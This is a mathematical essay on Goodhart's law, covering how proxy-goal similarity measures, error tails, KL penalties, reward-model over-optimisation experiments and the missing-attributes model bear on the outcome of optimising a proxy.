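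Choosing different weights does not help. At most 100 states can have a weight of 0.01 or more, at most a million can have a weight of a millionth or more, and so on. So if infinitely many states are terrible, some of them will fall below whatever threshold we set. Most goals have infinitely many terrible states, because things can go wrong in endlessly many ways. The problem is worse on a continuum, where single points usually have zero weight. A proxy can then differ from the goal at just one point, which makes the average gap exactly zero, and still score that point highest.

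The N*e* bound for finite lists is a special case. Only the gaps at the best state *s* and the proxy's favourite *u* matter for it, so if *w* is the smaller of their two weights, an average gap of *e* guarantees that:

regret ≤ *e*/*w*

With N equal weights, *w* is 1/N and the bound is N*e*, so for a given average gap the bound gets weaker as N grows. With infinitely many states, *w* can be arbitrarily small, so there is no guarantee unless we know something about where *s* and *u* lie.

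Limited optimisation pressure brings a guarantee back, provided the optimiser draws its candidates according to the same weights. Suppose it uses best-of-*n* sampling. The loss from keeping the proxy's favourite candidate instead of the best one drawn is at most the sum of their two gaps, and so at most the sum of the gaps of all *n* candidates. That sum is *ne* on average, which gives:

average loss ≤ *ne*

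The limit now depends on the number of draws instead of the number of states. With *m* at 20, choosing from a thousand draws loses at most 0.002 on average, but a million draws would include the terrible state 61% of the time. OpenAI found that best-of-64 beat its reinforcement learning model for WebGPT, a language model that looks up answers on the web. With 64 draws, the limit would be 64*e*. An optimiser that searches differently, such as by making repeated small changes that raise the proxy score, may reach a state quickly even if that state has very little weight.

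### Which weights to use

Uniform weights do not depend on anyone's behaviour, so they do not neglect a state merely because nobody has visited it yet. They require a finite list or a bounded continuum, and they assume that the chosen list or coordinate divides up the possibilities sensibly. Often it doesn't. If every combination of pixel values counts equally, almost all images are random static, and two metrics that agree about static look nearly identical whatever they do with photographs. (A similar objection arises in the dispute over uniform weights for the angle between two reward functions.)

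Weights taken from current behaviour avoid this, and they are easy to get, because a record of past behaviour is already a sample from them. Using them assumes that optimisation will not change behaviour much. If a certain kind of state has not occurred in a million independent observations, we can be about 95% confident that its weight is below three in a million. That is reassuring if the optimiser will draw a hundred candidates, but if it draws a million, it would have a 95% chance of finding a state whose weight is three in a million. The Mirage experiment, covered with EPIC below, shows what can go wrong when the weights miss the states that matter.

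Using expected future behaviour instead puts the weight where the optimiser will go. This assumes that we can predict the result of optimisation before comparing the proxies. Different proxies also lead to different behaviour, and if each has its own weights, the results no longer form a single distance. These weights can also hide errors that cause regret. Suppose the true goal is 1 at state *a* and 0.5 at state *b*, and the proxy is 0 at *a* and 0.5 at *b*. Optimising the proxy leads to *b*, where its score is right, so the average gap under future behaviour is zero. The regret is still 0.5, because the proxy is wrong at *a*, which gets no weight.

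Splitting the weight equally between the state with the highest proxy value and the truly best state would fix this, since regret would then be at most 2*e*. But choosing these weights requires knowing the truly best state, which would make the proxy unnecessary.

Someone who is unsure between two weightings can also mix them. If half of each state's weight comes from current behaviour and half from a guess about the future, an average gap of *e* under the mixture means an average gap of at most 2*e* under either one. The simplicity prior extends this idea to every computable weighting. It gives a state *x* the weight 2^−K(*x*), where K(*x*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a description of *x*. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016), which puts such weights on the functions to be optimised, gives an equivalent definition, in which an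 object's weight is the probability that a universal computer prints it when running a program made of random coin flips. Simple objects are printed more often because they have short programs, which require fewer flips to land a particular way.

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes these weights as a rigorous form of Occam's razor and states that they give every object at least as much weight as any other computable weighting does, up to a constant factor. The factor is roughly 2 to the power of the number of bits needed to describe the other weighting. If a proxy has an average gap of *e* under the simplicity prior, its average gap under a weighting that takes 20 bits to describe is at most about a million times *e*.

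The simplicity prior also partly answers the argument about low-weight states. *Average-Case Complexity* proves a theorem by Levin, Li and Vitányi about programs that answer yes-or-no questions about strings of bits. If, for every *n*, the strings of length *n* that a program gets wrong have a total simplicity weight of at most 1/*n*³, then the program gets only finitely many strings wrong. The phrase "the first string of length *n* that this program gets wrong" describes such a string in little more than the number of bits needed to write *n*, so the string must have a weight of roughly 1/*n*, or slightly less. For large *n* that is more than 1/*n*³, so there can't be such a string.

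The same reasoning works for proxies. "The state with the highest score under U" describes the state *u*, so if a program can carry out the search, *u* is hardly more complex than U itself. A proxy that takes *k* bits to write down therefore has a top state with a weight of at least about 2^−*k*. If the true goal also takes at most *k* bits, the earlier bound becomes, up to a constant factor:

regret ≤ 2^*k* × *e*

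A proxy with a single exception at an obscure state can still defeat the comparison, but only if it is complex enough to specify that state. The factor in the bound is about a million for a 20-bit proxy, and for a learned reward model with billions of parameters the bound is useless in practice. Also, no program can calculate K(*x*) for every *x*. The weights depend on the programming language too. Changing the language changes them only by a bounded factor, but a factor of two was enough to reverse the verdict on Proxy 2 and Proxy 3.

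### Smoothness as an alternative to weights

Another approach is to rule out isolated exceptions. Suppose there is a distance between states, and that neither metric changes by more than L per unit of distance. Check the two metrics on a grid of states chosen so that every state lies within a distance *d* of some grid point. If they differ by at most *e* on the grid, then for any state *x* with a nearby grid point *g*:

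|U(*x*) − V(*x*)| ≤ |U(*x*) − U(*g*)| + |U(*g*) − V(*g*)| + |V(*g*) − V(*x*)| ≤ L*d* + *e* + L*d*

The gap is at most *e* + 2L*d* everywhere, and since regret is at most twice the largest gap:

regret ≤ 2(*e* + 2L*d*)

If L is 1 and both *d* and *e* are 0.01, for example, regret is at most 0.06. The bound holds under any optimisation pressure and requires no weights. A high peak in a smooth proxy must also be wide, so a fine enough grid will have a point on it.

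The number of checks grows quickly with the number of coordinates, however. If we measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, a grid with 100 values per coordinate needs 100 points for one coordinate and 10²⁰ for ten. For spaces of curves, a finite grid may not be enough. The proof by Hunt and colleagues uses infinitely many separate balls, whose centres are so far apart that each needs its own grid point once *d* is small.

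The metrics may not be smooth either. One more lorry can make a bridge collapse, so a small change in load can cause a large change in value. Learned proxies can also change steeply where people see no difference. *Distance Functions are Hard* mentions GoogLeNet, an image classifier that took a slightly altered picture of a panda for a gibbon with 99% confidence. A comment on the post attributes such errors to deep learning models having only a weak tendency to give nearby inputs similar outputs. If distance is measured by changes in pixels, L is then very large and the bound is too loose to use.

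The approach also depends on having a suitable distance between states of the world. *Distance Functions are Hard* gives the example of what would have happened if Abraham Lincoln had not been assassinated. To answer, we need the closest world in which he lived, but it is unclear whether in that world he survived his wounds, the shot missed, or someone discovered the plot the day before. The post concludes, with medium confidence, that such a distance probably depends on values, so defining it is as hard as specifying the goal.

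One commenter disagrees, suggesting that agents with almost any goals could agree on a distance with little loss to each. Another replies that "almost any" depends on how goals are weighted, which is itself a kind of value judgement.

The smoothness bound supports the post's conclusion. If we define the distance between two states as the larger of their difference in U and their difference in V, both metrics are smooth with L = 1. But to build the grid we would need to know V at every state. A distance that ignores V can place a safe bridge next to a collapsed one.

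### Metrics without a limit

So far the true goal has had a best and a worst value. If it has no upper limit, its range is infinite and we can't express regret as a share of that range. There may also be no best state. Normalising by variance can fail too. With halving weights, a metric that scores state *n* at 2^(*n*/2) has a mean of about 2.4, but its variance is infinite, so its correlation with other metrics is undefined. If the score is 2^*n*, even the mean is infinite.

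For a particular metric we can avoid this by choosing weights that shrink faster, but the simplicity prior's weights shrink too slowly. De Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that a computable utility function has well-defined averages under weights of this type only if it is bounded. His proof concerns an agent that does not know which computable function describes its environment and gives every candidate that fits the evidence a positive probability, with a computable lower bound. Some short programs print numbers so large that the utility grows faster than the probability falls. Infinitely many terms of the average then have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum does not converge.

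*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly. If the agent's utility has no computable upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined, so the agent cannot use it to rank policies.

Capping the metric makes the averages finite again, but it changes the goal. Without a cap, an even chance of 1,000 or nothing averages 500, so it is better than a certain 100. Capping the metric at 100 reduces that average to 50, so the certain 100 becomes better.

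## When the proxy is the goal plus an error

Many analyses of Goodhart's law treat the proxy as the true goal plus an error:

U = V + X

Any proxy U can be written as the goal V plus an error X, because we can define X as U − V. This restricts the proxy only if we also assume something about X. A common assumption is that the error is independent of the goal, so good and bad states have the same distribution of errors. Even then, two proxies that correlate equally well with the goal can give very different results under strong optimisation, depending on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

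### Two errors with the same variance

Suppose that V follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) across the states, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that X does too. U then has a variance of 2, and its correlation with V is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Since V and X have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any score:

E[V | U = *u*] = *u*/2

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normally distributed errors. The goal's share of the score is Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)), where V is the goal and X is the error. The goal is therefore lower than the score but keeps rising with it.

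Now let X follow Student's *t* distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to a variance of 1 so that the correlation is still 0.71. This distribution also has a single peak, but the probability of an error above *x* shrinks only like 1/*x*³.

| Proxy score | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, Student's *t* error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
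| 4 | 2 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 |

With the second error, the expected goal peaks at a proxy score of about 3, which roughly one state in 60 exceeds, and falls back towards its average of 0 at higher scores. At scores of 1 and 2, this proxy is better than the other, so a test on ordinary states could favour it.

For example, a score of 6 can come from a goal value of 3 and an error of 3, or from a goal value of 0 and an error of 6. With normal errors, the even split is about 8,100 times as likely, because each extra unit of V or X reduces the likelihood by a larger factor than the last. With the *t* error, the single large error is about seven times as likely as the even split. At a score of 20, it is more than 10²⁰ times as likely.

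### How heavy a tail is too heavy

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−*cx*), and light-tailed otherwise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about picking at random among the states that score at least *t*. Both assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

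- The expected goal returns to its overall average as *t* grows if X is subexponential and has a sufficiently heavier tail than V. Subexponential is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. It means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a large *x* about twice as often as one error does, which is what happens when a single error accounts for the whole sum. "Sufficiently heavier" means that *t*^*p* × P(V > *t*)/P(X > *t*) goes to zero for some *p* above 1.
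- The expected goal grows without limit if V has no upper limit and P(X > *t* + 1)/P(X > *t*) goes to zero. Normal errors meet this condition.

Exponential errors meet neither condition. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average goal plateaus as selection gets stricter. With a correlation of 0.9, for example, it reaches 0.86 when only the top 14% of states by proxy remain, and stays there under stricter selection.

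These results qualify an earlier post, *Constructing Goodhart*, which argues that a goal plus unrelated noise produces no Goodhart effect because the top-scoring state will tend to have both high noise and a high goal value. That holds for normal errors but not for heavy-tailed ones. However, the post's aim was to find cases where optimising is worse than not optimising at all, and independent errors never produce those. A state with a higher V is always at least as likely to pass the threshold, so selection cannot lower the average goal value. Kwa and colleagues call the return to the average "catastrophic Goodhart", which is a strong term for an outcome no worse than a random pick.

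### Correlation among the top scorers

El-Mhamdi and Hoang propose computing the correlation between U and V only among the share α of states with the highest proxy scores. They call it weak Goodhart if this correlation goes to zero as α shrinks, and strong Goodhart if it becomes negative.

The correlation between the proxy and the goal can fall to zero in the limit even as optimising the proxy keeps raising the goal. In the normal example, the correlation is 0.71 over all states, 0.30 in the top 1% and 0.22 in the top 0.01%, but the average goal rises from 1.9 in the top 1% to 2.8 in the top 0.01%.

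A negative correlation is more serious. It arises when the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, so its probability density shrinks like 1/*x*^β. A state with a low V needs a large error to pass the threshold. With a power law, the larger the error required, the further the actual error exceeds it on average, so among the states that pass, the worst ones tend to have the highest scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation can approach −1/2 when β is near 4, even if the error is tiny compared with the goal over the whole set of states.

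They also offer a rule of thumb that, with an overall correlation of ρ, the selected share should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1). The minimum is 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is only a rough guide, since with a correlation of 0.9, selection was useful down to 14% when the errors were exponential, and there is no such limit when they are independent and normal. But their simulation of a recommender system illustrates the danger of selecting too small a share. They drew 100,000 versions of a simple algorithm and scored each with a proxy that underestimated how addictive its recommendations were and had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The version with the highest proxy score achieved 986 on the true goal, while the best version achieved 56,539.

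### Errors that depend on the goal

Independence is hard to defend for real proxies. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. It may keep rewarding length after it stops helping, so its errors are largest for overly long answers.

Dependence can reverse the results even when every error is normal. Let V be normal with variance 1 and X be independent with variance 4. The expected goal is then a fifth of the proxy score and grows without limit. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the error disappears from every state whose goal value lies outside the range from −1 to 1. The proxy is now more accurate, but the expected goal can no longer grow without limit, because nearly all very high scores come from states inside that range. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is in fact 1, since states near the upper end of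 the range need the smallest errors to pass.)

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a more general version. If the errors are normal but their spread depends on the goal value, and the goal is bounded, then strong optimisation leads to the goal value where the spread is largest. If the worst states have the most variable errors, the result is worse than a random pick. In their simulations this happened with a proxy that ranked up to 83% of pairs correctly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case with power-law errors that have the same mean and variance at every goal value but a heavier tail for worse states. The expected goal then falls without limit.

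In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption and classify outcomes mainly by what happens to the goal, so their "strong" outcome is more severe than the earlier paper's.

| Case | Expected goal as the threshold rises | Correlation above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Goes to its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Goes to its maximum | Goes to zero |
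| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Any |
| Strong | Goes to its minimum | Any |

By these definitions, the normal example above is benign and the *t* example is weak. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if V and X are jointly normal and V varies more than X, the outcome is benign whatever the correlation between them. For a high threshold *m*, with *a* and *b* as the variances of V and X and *c* as their covariance:

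E[V | U > *m*] ≈ *m* × (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

The numerator is the covariance between V and U, so in the jointly normal case, a positive correlation between goal and proxy guarantees that optimisation helps.

Their example of the strong case has an exponentially distributed goal, which cannot go below 0, and a power-law error that tends to be large when the goal is small. The expected goal then shrinks like 1/*m*^(*b* − 1), where *b* is now the power in the error's density. Doubling the threshold *m* divides the expected goal by 4 if *b* is 3 and by 16 if *b* is 5. A larger *b* means a lighter tail, so the lighter tail does more harm here, because a large error then requires an even smaller goal value. When errors depend on the goal, the weight of the tail is therefore not enough to judge the harm.

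### Penalties for departing from a base model

Developers who train a language model on a reward model usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model, where the reward model is most reliable. The training then maximises E[U] − β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities P have moved from the base model's probabilities Q:

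KL = Σ P(*x*) log(P(*x*)/Q(*x*))

Kwa and colleagues prove that a penalty on KL divergence from the base model can fail. If proxy scores under the base model are heavy-tailed, then for any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy meets the target within the budget. It does so by slightly raising the probability of outputs with extreme scores.

In the *t* example, raising the probability of scores above 1,000 to 1% increases the average proxy score by about 15, with a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.17 nats. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in 100,000 gives about the same gain with a KL of only 0.0003 nats. With normal errors, the same gain would require a KL of at least 56 nats. The extreme outputs have almost exactly average goal values, so the policy's average goal value hardly changes. More generally, if the goal itself is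 light-tailed, a policy with a KL close to zero cannot be much better than the base model on the true goal, whatever its proxy score.

If V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the penalty works, and weakening it raises the expected goal without limit.

The negative result shows that bad policies with a low penalty exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy score and the KL divergence would both grow during training. A bounded reward rules out the problem, although capping a metric can change the goal.

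Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested the effect of tails. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a small reward model's scores and used a stronger reward model as the true goal. To make the tails heavier, they raised the size of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign, which leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. Under a KL penalty, the true score rose and then collapsed. It was much more stable under Rényi divergences, which penalise large increases in probability more heavily (the chi-squared penalties under "Closeness measured on behaviour already seen" are closely related). The original and transformed proxies led to different results, although pair agreement cannot distinguish them.

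### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on this subject in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the true goal. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

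They measured optimisation pressure by KL. For best-of-*n* this has a simple formula. If *u* is the share of outputs that a given output beats, best-of-*n* multiplies its probability by *nu*^(*n* − 1), and averaging the logarithm of that factor gives:

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The formula gives 3.2 nats for *n* = 64, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that it is in general an upper bound, and ties between outputs can make the true value smaller.

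Writing *d* for the square root of KL, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

- Best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β are unrelated to the earlier uses of these letters, and they differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The gain returns to zero at four times the KL of the peak for best-of-*n*, and at about seven times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then found that it held up to *n* = 60,000.

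Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, though fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave little improvement over chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so KL is a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between methods. In this set-up, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

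Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall in gold score, because with such errors the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that the error and the goal are not independent, since the reward models they examined did not look heavy-tailed.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how far a given amount of data lets us optimise. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used best-of-*n* with up to 8,192 draws. The highest gold score reached grew roughly like the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. (A fit to log M itself was almost as good for the smallest proxy, but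 growth like √M fitted much worse.) Their theory, which assumes normally distributed goal values, gives an upper limit:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2*p*M)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the goal and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once KL exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit. More data can, but very slowly. Doubling the limit requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion.

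### The tails of current reward models

The evidence so far suggests that ordinary reward models rarely have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues plotted the scores that a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave to text from a chat model, and the distribution looked approximately normal. Results for random strings of text were less clear. Zhang and colleagues also say that scores from common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to create heavy tails artificially. Light-tailed scores suggest that the error is light-tailed too, but they don't show whether the error depends on the goal.

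Gui and colleagues measured that relationship more directly, using answers that a program or an answer key could mark right or wrong. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt, and checked whether the top eighth of answers by proxy score was more often correct than the average answer. It was in 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, and the six exceptions were all in programming. In one exception, accuracy peaked at best-of-2 and had dropped by 6 percentage points at best-of-32. In three others, any selection reduced accuracy, with losses of 8 to 17 points.

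This test predicted very well where a limit on *n* would help, but pair agreement did about as well. The spread of the top scores, which can be measured without correct answers, did worse than guessing. This is a reason for caution about methods that use only scores, such as *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which estimates the tail of the proxy's scores for each prompt and adjusts how aggressively it selects. Gui and colleagues could not test that method itself, however.

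Right and wrong answers can also trade places at a high *n*. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers normal scores for both, where right answers have the higher mean μ but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation σ. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly:

*n* = exp((μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²))

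If the means differ by 1, the safe number of draws is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. A small error in estimating the standard deviations can therefore greatly change the safe number of draws.

### What a similarity measure must include

A single correlation is not enough, since it was 0.71 for both proxies at the start of this section. The missing information is the average goal value at each proxy rank. Write Q(*u*) for the average of V among states that beat a share *u* of all states on the proxy. Gui and colleagues use the identity:

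average goal under best-of-*n* = ∫ Q(*u*) *nu*^(*n* − 1) d*u*

As *n* grows, nearly all the weight moves to roughly the top 1/*n* of the ranking. The average goal can fall only if Q decreases somewhere, so a measure for this kind of optimisation should report Q near the top, at the intended optimisation pressure. Q automatically captures any dependence between goal and error. For training that uses the size of the scores as well as their order, the measure should also include the tail of U, as the experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows.

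We can learn Q from data only up to a point. If two proxies have the same Q except in the top share δ, their results under best-of-*n* differ by at most *n*δ times the range of the goal. If δ is one in a million, the difference is at most 0.1% of the range for a thousand draws, so we could hardly tell the proxies apart with a test of that size. At a million draws, the bound allows completely different results. A guarantee for unlimited optimisation must therefore assume something about errors that nobody has observed yet.

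## Proxies that leave out part of the goal

We can reason about errors that nobody has observed by assuming something about their cause. Many proxies go wrong because they leave something out. A step count leaves out injuries, and a recommender system that maximises clicks doesn't account for the effects on the people who click. If the goal depends on several attributes of the world, one measure of closeness is the share of those attributes that the proxy contains. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes conditions under which this share eventually makes no difference. Under those conditions, a proxy that leaves out one attribute in a hundred can do unlimited harm, just like one that leaves out 99.

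### The missing-attributes model

In their model, a state is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. The assumptions are:

- The true goal V is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- Resources are limited. A state is affordable only if its cost C is at most zero, and C is also continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a floor, a value below which it cannot fall.
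- The proxy U depends on fewer than L attributes. It is continuous and rises with each attribute that it contains.
- The optimiser moves gradually through feasible states and eventually brings U to its highest feasible value, or raises it without limit if there is no highest value. Its path can otherwise be anything.

If this process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor there. Suppose one of them were above its floor. Lowering it slightly would not change U but would free some resources, and spending those on an attribute in the proxy would raise U. The state would therefore not be the proxy's maximum.

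This need not be harmful, since the floor may be high or the attribute unimportant. The main theorem says when harm is certain. It states that these two conditions are equivalent:

- For every number *v*, the set of states with C ≤ 0 and V ≥ *v* is compact, meaning that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction.
- For every *v*, every proxy of the kind described and every attribute missing from it, there is some level such that, if the attribute's floor is below that level, optimising U eventually brings V to *v* or lower.

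If U keeps returning towards its maximum without settling there, V can rise again, but it keeps dropping to *v* or lower. Compactness here roughly means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or bad.

### Dividing a budget

Suppose someone divides a budget of 10 between two things, so that a + b = 10. The true goal is V = ln a + ln b, and the proxy is U = a.

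| a | b | V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Starting from a = 1, optimising the proxy helps until a reaches 5. It then does harm, and past a = 9 the result is worse than the starting point. V has no lower limit, because ln b falls without end as b approaches zero. (Logarithms need positive numbers, whereas the model allows any. Taking *x* = ln a and *y* = ln b as the attributes solves this, with V = *x* + *y* and C = e^*x* + e^*y* − 10.)

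The next table starts from a = b = 5, where V is 3.22, and changes one condition at a time.

| Condition removed | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resources | a and b have separate limits of 10 | a rises to 10 while b can stay at 5, giving V = 3.91 |
| Compactness | V = 2a + b, with a floor of 0 for b | V rises from 15 to 20 |
| Low floor | b cannot fall below 4 | V falls only to 3.18 |
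| Missing attribute | U = 2 ln a + ln b | a settles at 6.67, giving V = 3.10 |
| Proxy that always rises | U equals a up to 5 and is constant after that | No reason to take anything from b, so V can stay at 3.22 |
| Full optimisation | The process stops at a = 6 | V = 3.18 |

A proxy can include every attribute in the goal and still be unsafe, so the share of attributes it includes is a poor measure of how close it is to the goal. For example, U = 1.01a + b includes both attributes, but maximising it puts the whole budget into a. The proxy 2 ln a + ln b has much less accurate relative weights but does far less harm, because it has diminishing returns, as the goal does.

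A particular proxy can also fail without compactness. A reply to *All I know is Goodhart* gives an example with V = *x* + 2*y*, U = *x* and the limit *x* + *y* ≤ 20. At the start, *x* = 2, *y* = 10 and V = 22. Raising *x* to 10 uses up the spare resources and brings V to 30. After that, more *x* means less *y*, and V drops to 20 when *x* reaches 20. The set of good, feasible states is not compact, since shifting resources from *x* to *y* always raises V. The theorem requires compactness because it covers every incomplete proxy, and the proxy U = *y* would do no harm here.

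Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell trace the fall to sensitivity, which they define as the extra value from a little more of an attribute, divided by its extra cost. In the budget example, the sensitivities are 1/a and 1/b. At a = 1, a little more spending on a adds nine times as much value as the same spending on b, and at a = 9 the reverse is true. Sensitivity can fall because value diminishes or because cost rises. In their simulated recommender system, cost rises. The goal is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four must add up to at most 100. Whichever two attributes they put in the proxy, V rose at first and later fell below its starting level.

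### Changing which attributes the proxy contains

Sensitivity also suggests how to choose an incomplete proxy. If the optimiser can hold the missing attributes constant, the proxy can be V with those attributes fixed at their current values. Every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in the goal. But keeping a large and partly unknown set of attributes constant is hard.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the optimiser lowers attributes missing from the proxy only as far as it needs to in order to raise the others. Without this assumption, it might destroy a large amount of a missing attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. With it, a proxy built from the most sensitive attributes guarantees improvement, but only near the current state. In the budget example, this means using a as the proxy below 5 and b above 5.

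Combining both ideas leads to the best state if V is concave (returns never increase), C is convex (marginal costs never fall) and compactness holds. At each step, the proxy contains the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, while the rest stay constant. Suppose three attributes share a budget of 10, V is the sum of their logarithms, and they start at 1, 3 and 6, where V is 2.89. Rebalancing the first and third gives 3.5, 3 and 3.5, which raises V to 3.604. Balancing the second with either of the others then raises V to 3.610, and the maximum is 3.612.

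Neth objects that this procedure requires measuring every attribute and its effect on the true goal, and people use proxies because they lack such measurements. Still, the result shows that how close an incomplete proxy is to the goal depends on the current state. With the goal and budget fixed, a is a good proxy at a = 1 but a harmful one at a = 9.

### Neth's two conditions

Neth also criticises the theorem itself, arguing that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it does not depend on where the floors are. If b cannot fall below 1, for example, compactness holds but V never drops below 2.20 along the budget line, so someone who starts with a = b = 2 and unspent money (V = 1.39) gains from optimising the proxy.

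The compactness condition is too strong because it rules out every goal with a lower limit. If V never falls below some number, the set of feasible states at least that good is the whole feasible set, including its most extreme states, and this set is not compact. We can replace V in the budget example with 1/(1 + e^−V), which lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states in the same order. It falls from 0.96 at a = 5 to 0.09 at a = 9.99, so optimising the proxy still greatly reduces it, but the compactness condition fails.

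This second objection has an easy answer. The proof considers one level *v* at a time, so if the set is compact for each *v* above the goal's lower limit, the proxy can still bring V down to any such level. The objection about floors is more serious, and Neth proposes two conditions that take them into account:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state that maximises V, at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor.
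- Actual Balance: at least one missing attribute is above its floor in the starting state, and every feasible state where that attribute is at its floor is worse than the starting state.

Fully optimising the proxy drives all the attributes it leaves out to their floors. Under Minimal Balance, the resulting state is therefore not the best one, so regret is positive. Under Actual Balance, the resulting state is worse than the starting state. The table below shows both conditions for the budget example, with unspent money allowed. Compactness holds in every row.

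| Floor for b | Start (a, b) | V at start | V after full optimisation | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5 | 3.22 | 2.20 | Holds | Holds |
| 1 | 2, 2 | 1.39 | 2.20 | Holds | Fails |
| 0.01 | 2, 2 | 1.39 | −2.30 | Holds | Holds |
| 6 | 2, 7 | 2.64 | 3.18 | Fails | Fails |

The conditions classify all four cases correctly. They also need less information about V than compactness does, because Actual Balance depends only on how V orders the states, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best. Neth considers Actual Balance plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. A university department that maximises its number of publications may gain by accepting slightly less significant papers, but if significance falls to its minimum, no number of papers makes up for it.

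However, Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it is meant to support. In the budget example, the proxy's final state is also the best state with b at its floor, so checking the condition means comparing V at the start with V at the end. The condition is more useful for explaining why a proxy failed than for predicting whether a new one will. Like the theorem, it applies only to the long run. Neth notes that predicting when the fall begins would require further assumptions about the path of optimisation.

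### The reverse Goodhart problem

All these results depend on facts about the goal. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Stuart Armstrong argues that some such facts are always necessary. He separates Goodhart's law into two claims. The first, that maximising the proxy U raises the goal V less than maximising V would, is trivially true. The second is that under strong optimisation V rises more slowly than U and eventually falls. This claim depends on facts about the goal, because for some goals the opposite happens.

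To construct such a goal, take any U and V for which V eventually falls, and define V′ = 2U − V. Where U and V are nearly equal, V′ is nearly equal to them too, so all three agree on ordinary states. But when V falls, V′ rises more than twice as fast as U. In the budget example (where U does not match V so closely, but the directions are the same):

| a | V | V′ = 2a − V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | −0.20 |
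| 5 | 3.22 | 6.78 |
| 9 | 2.20 | 15.80 |
| 9.99 | −2.30 | 22.28 |

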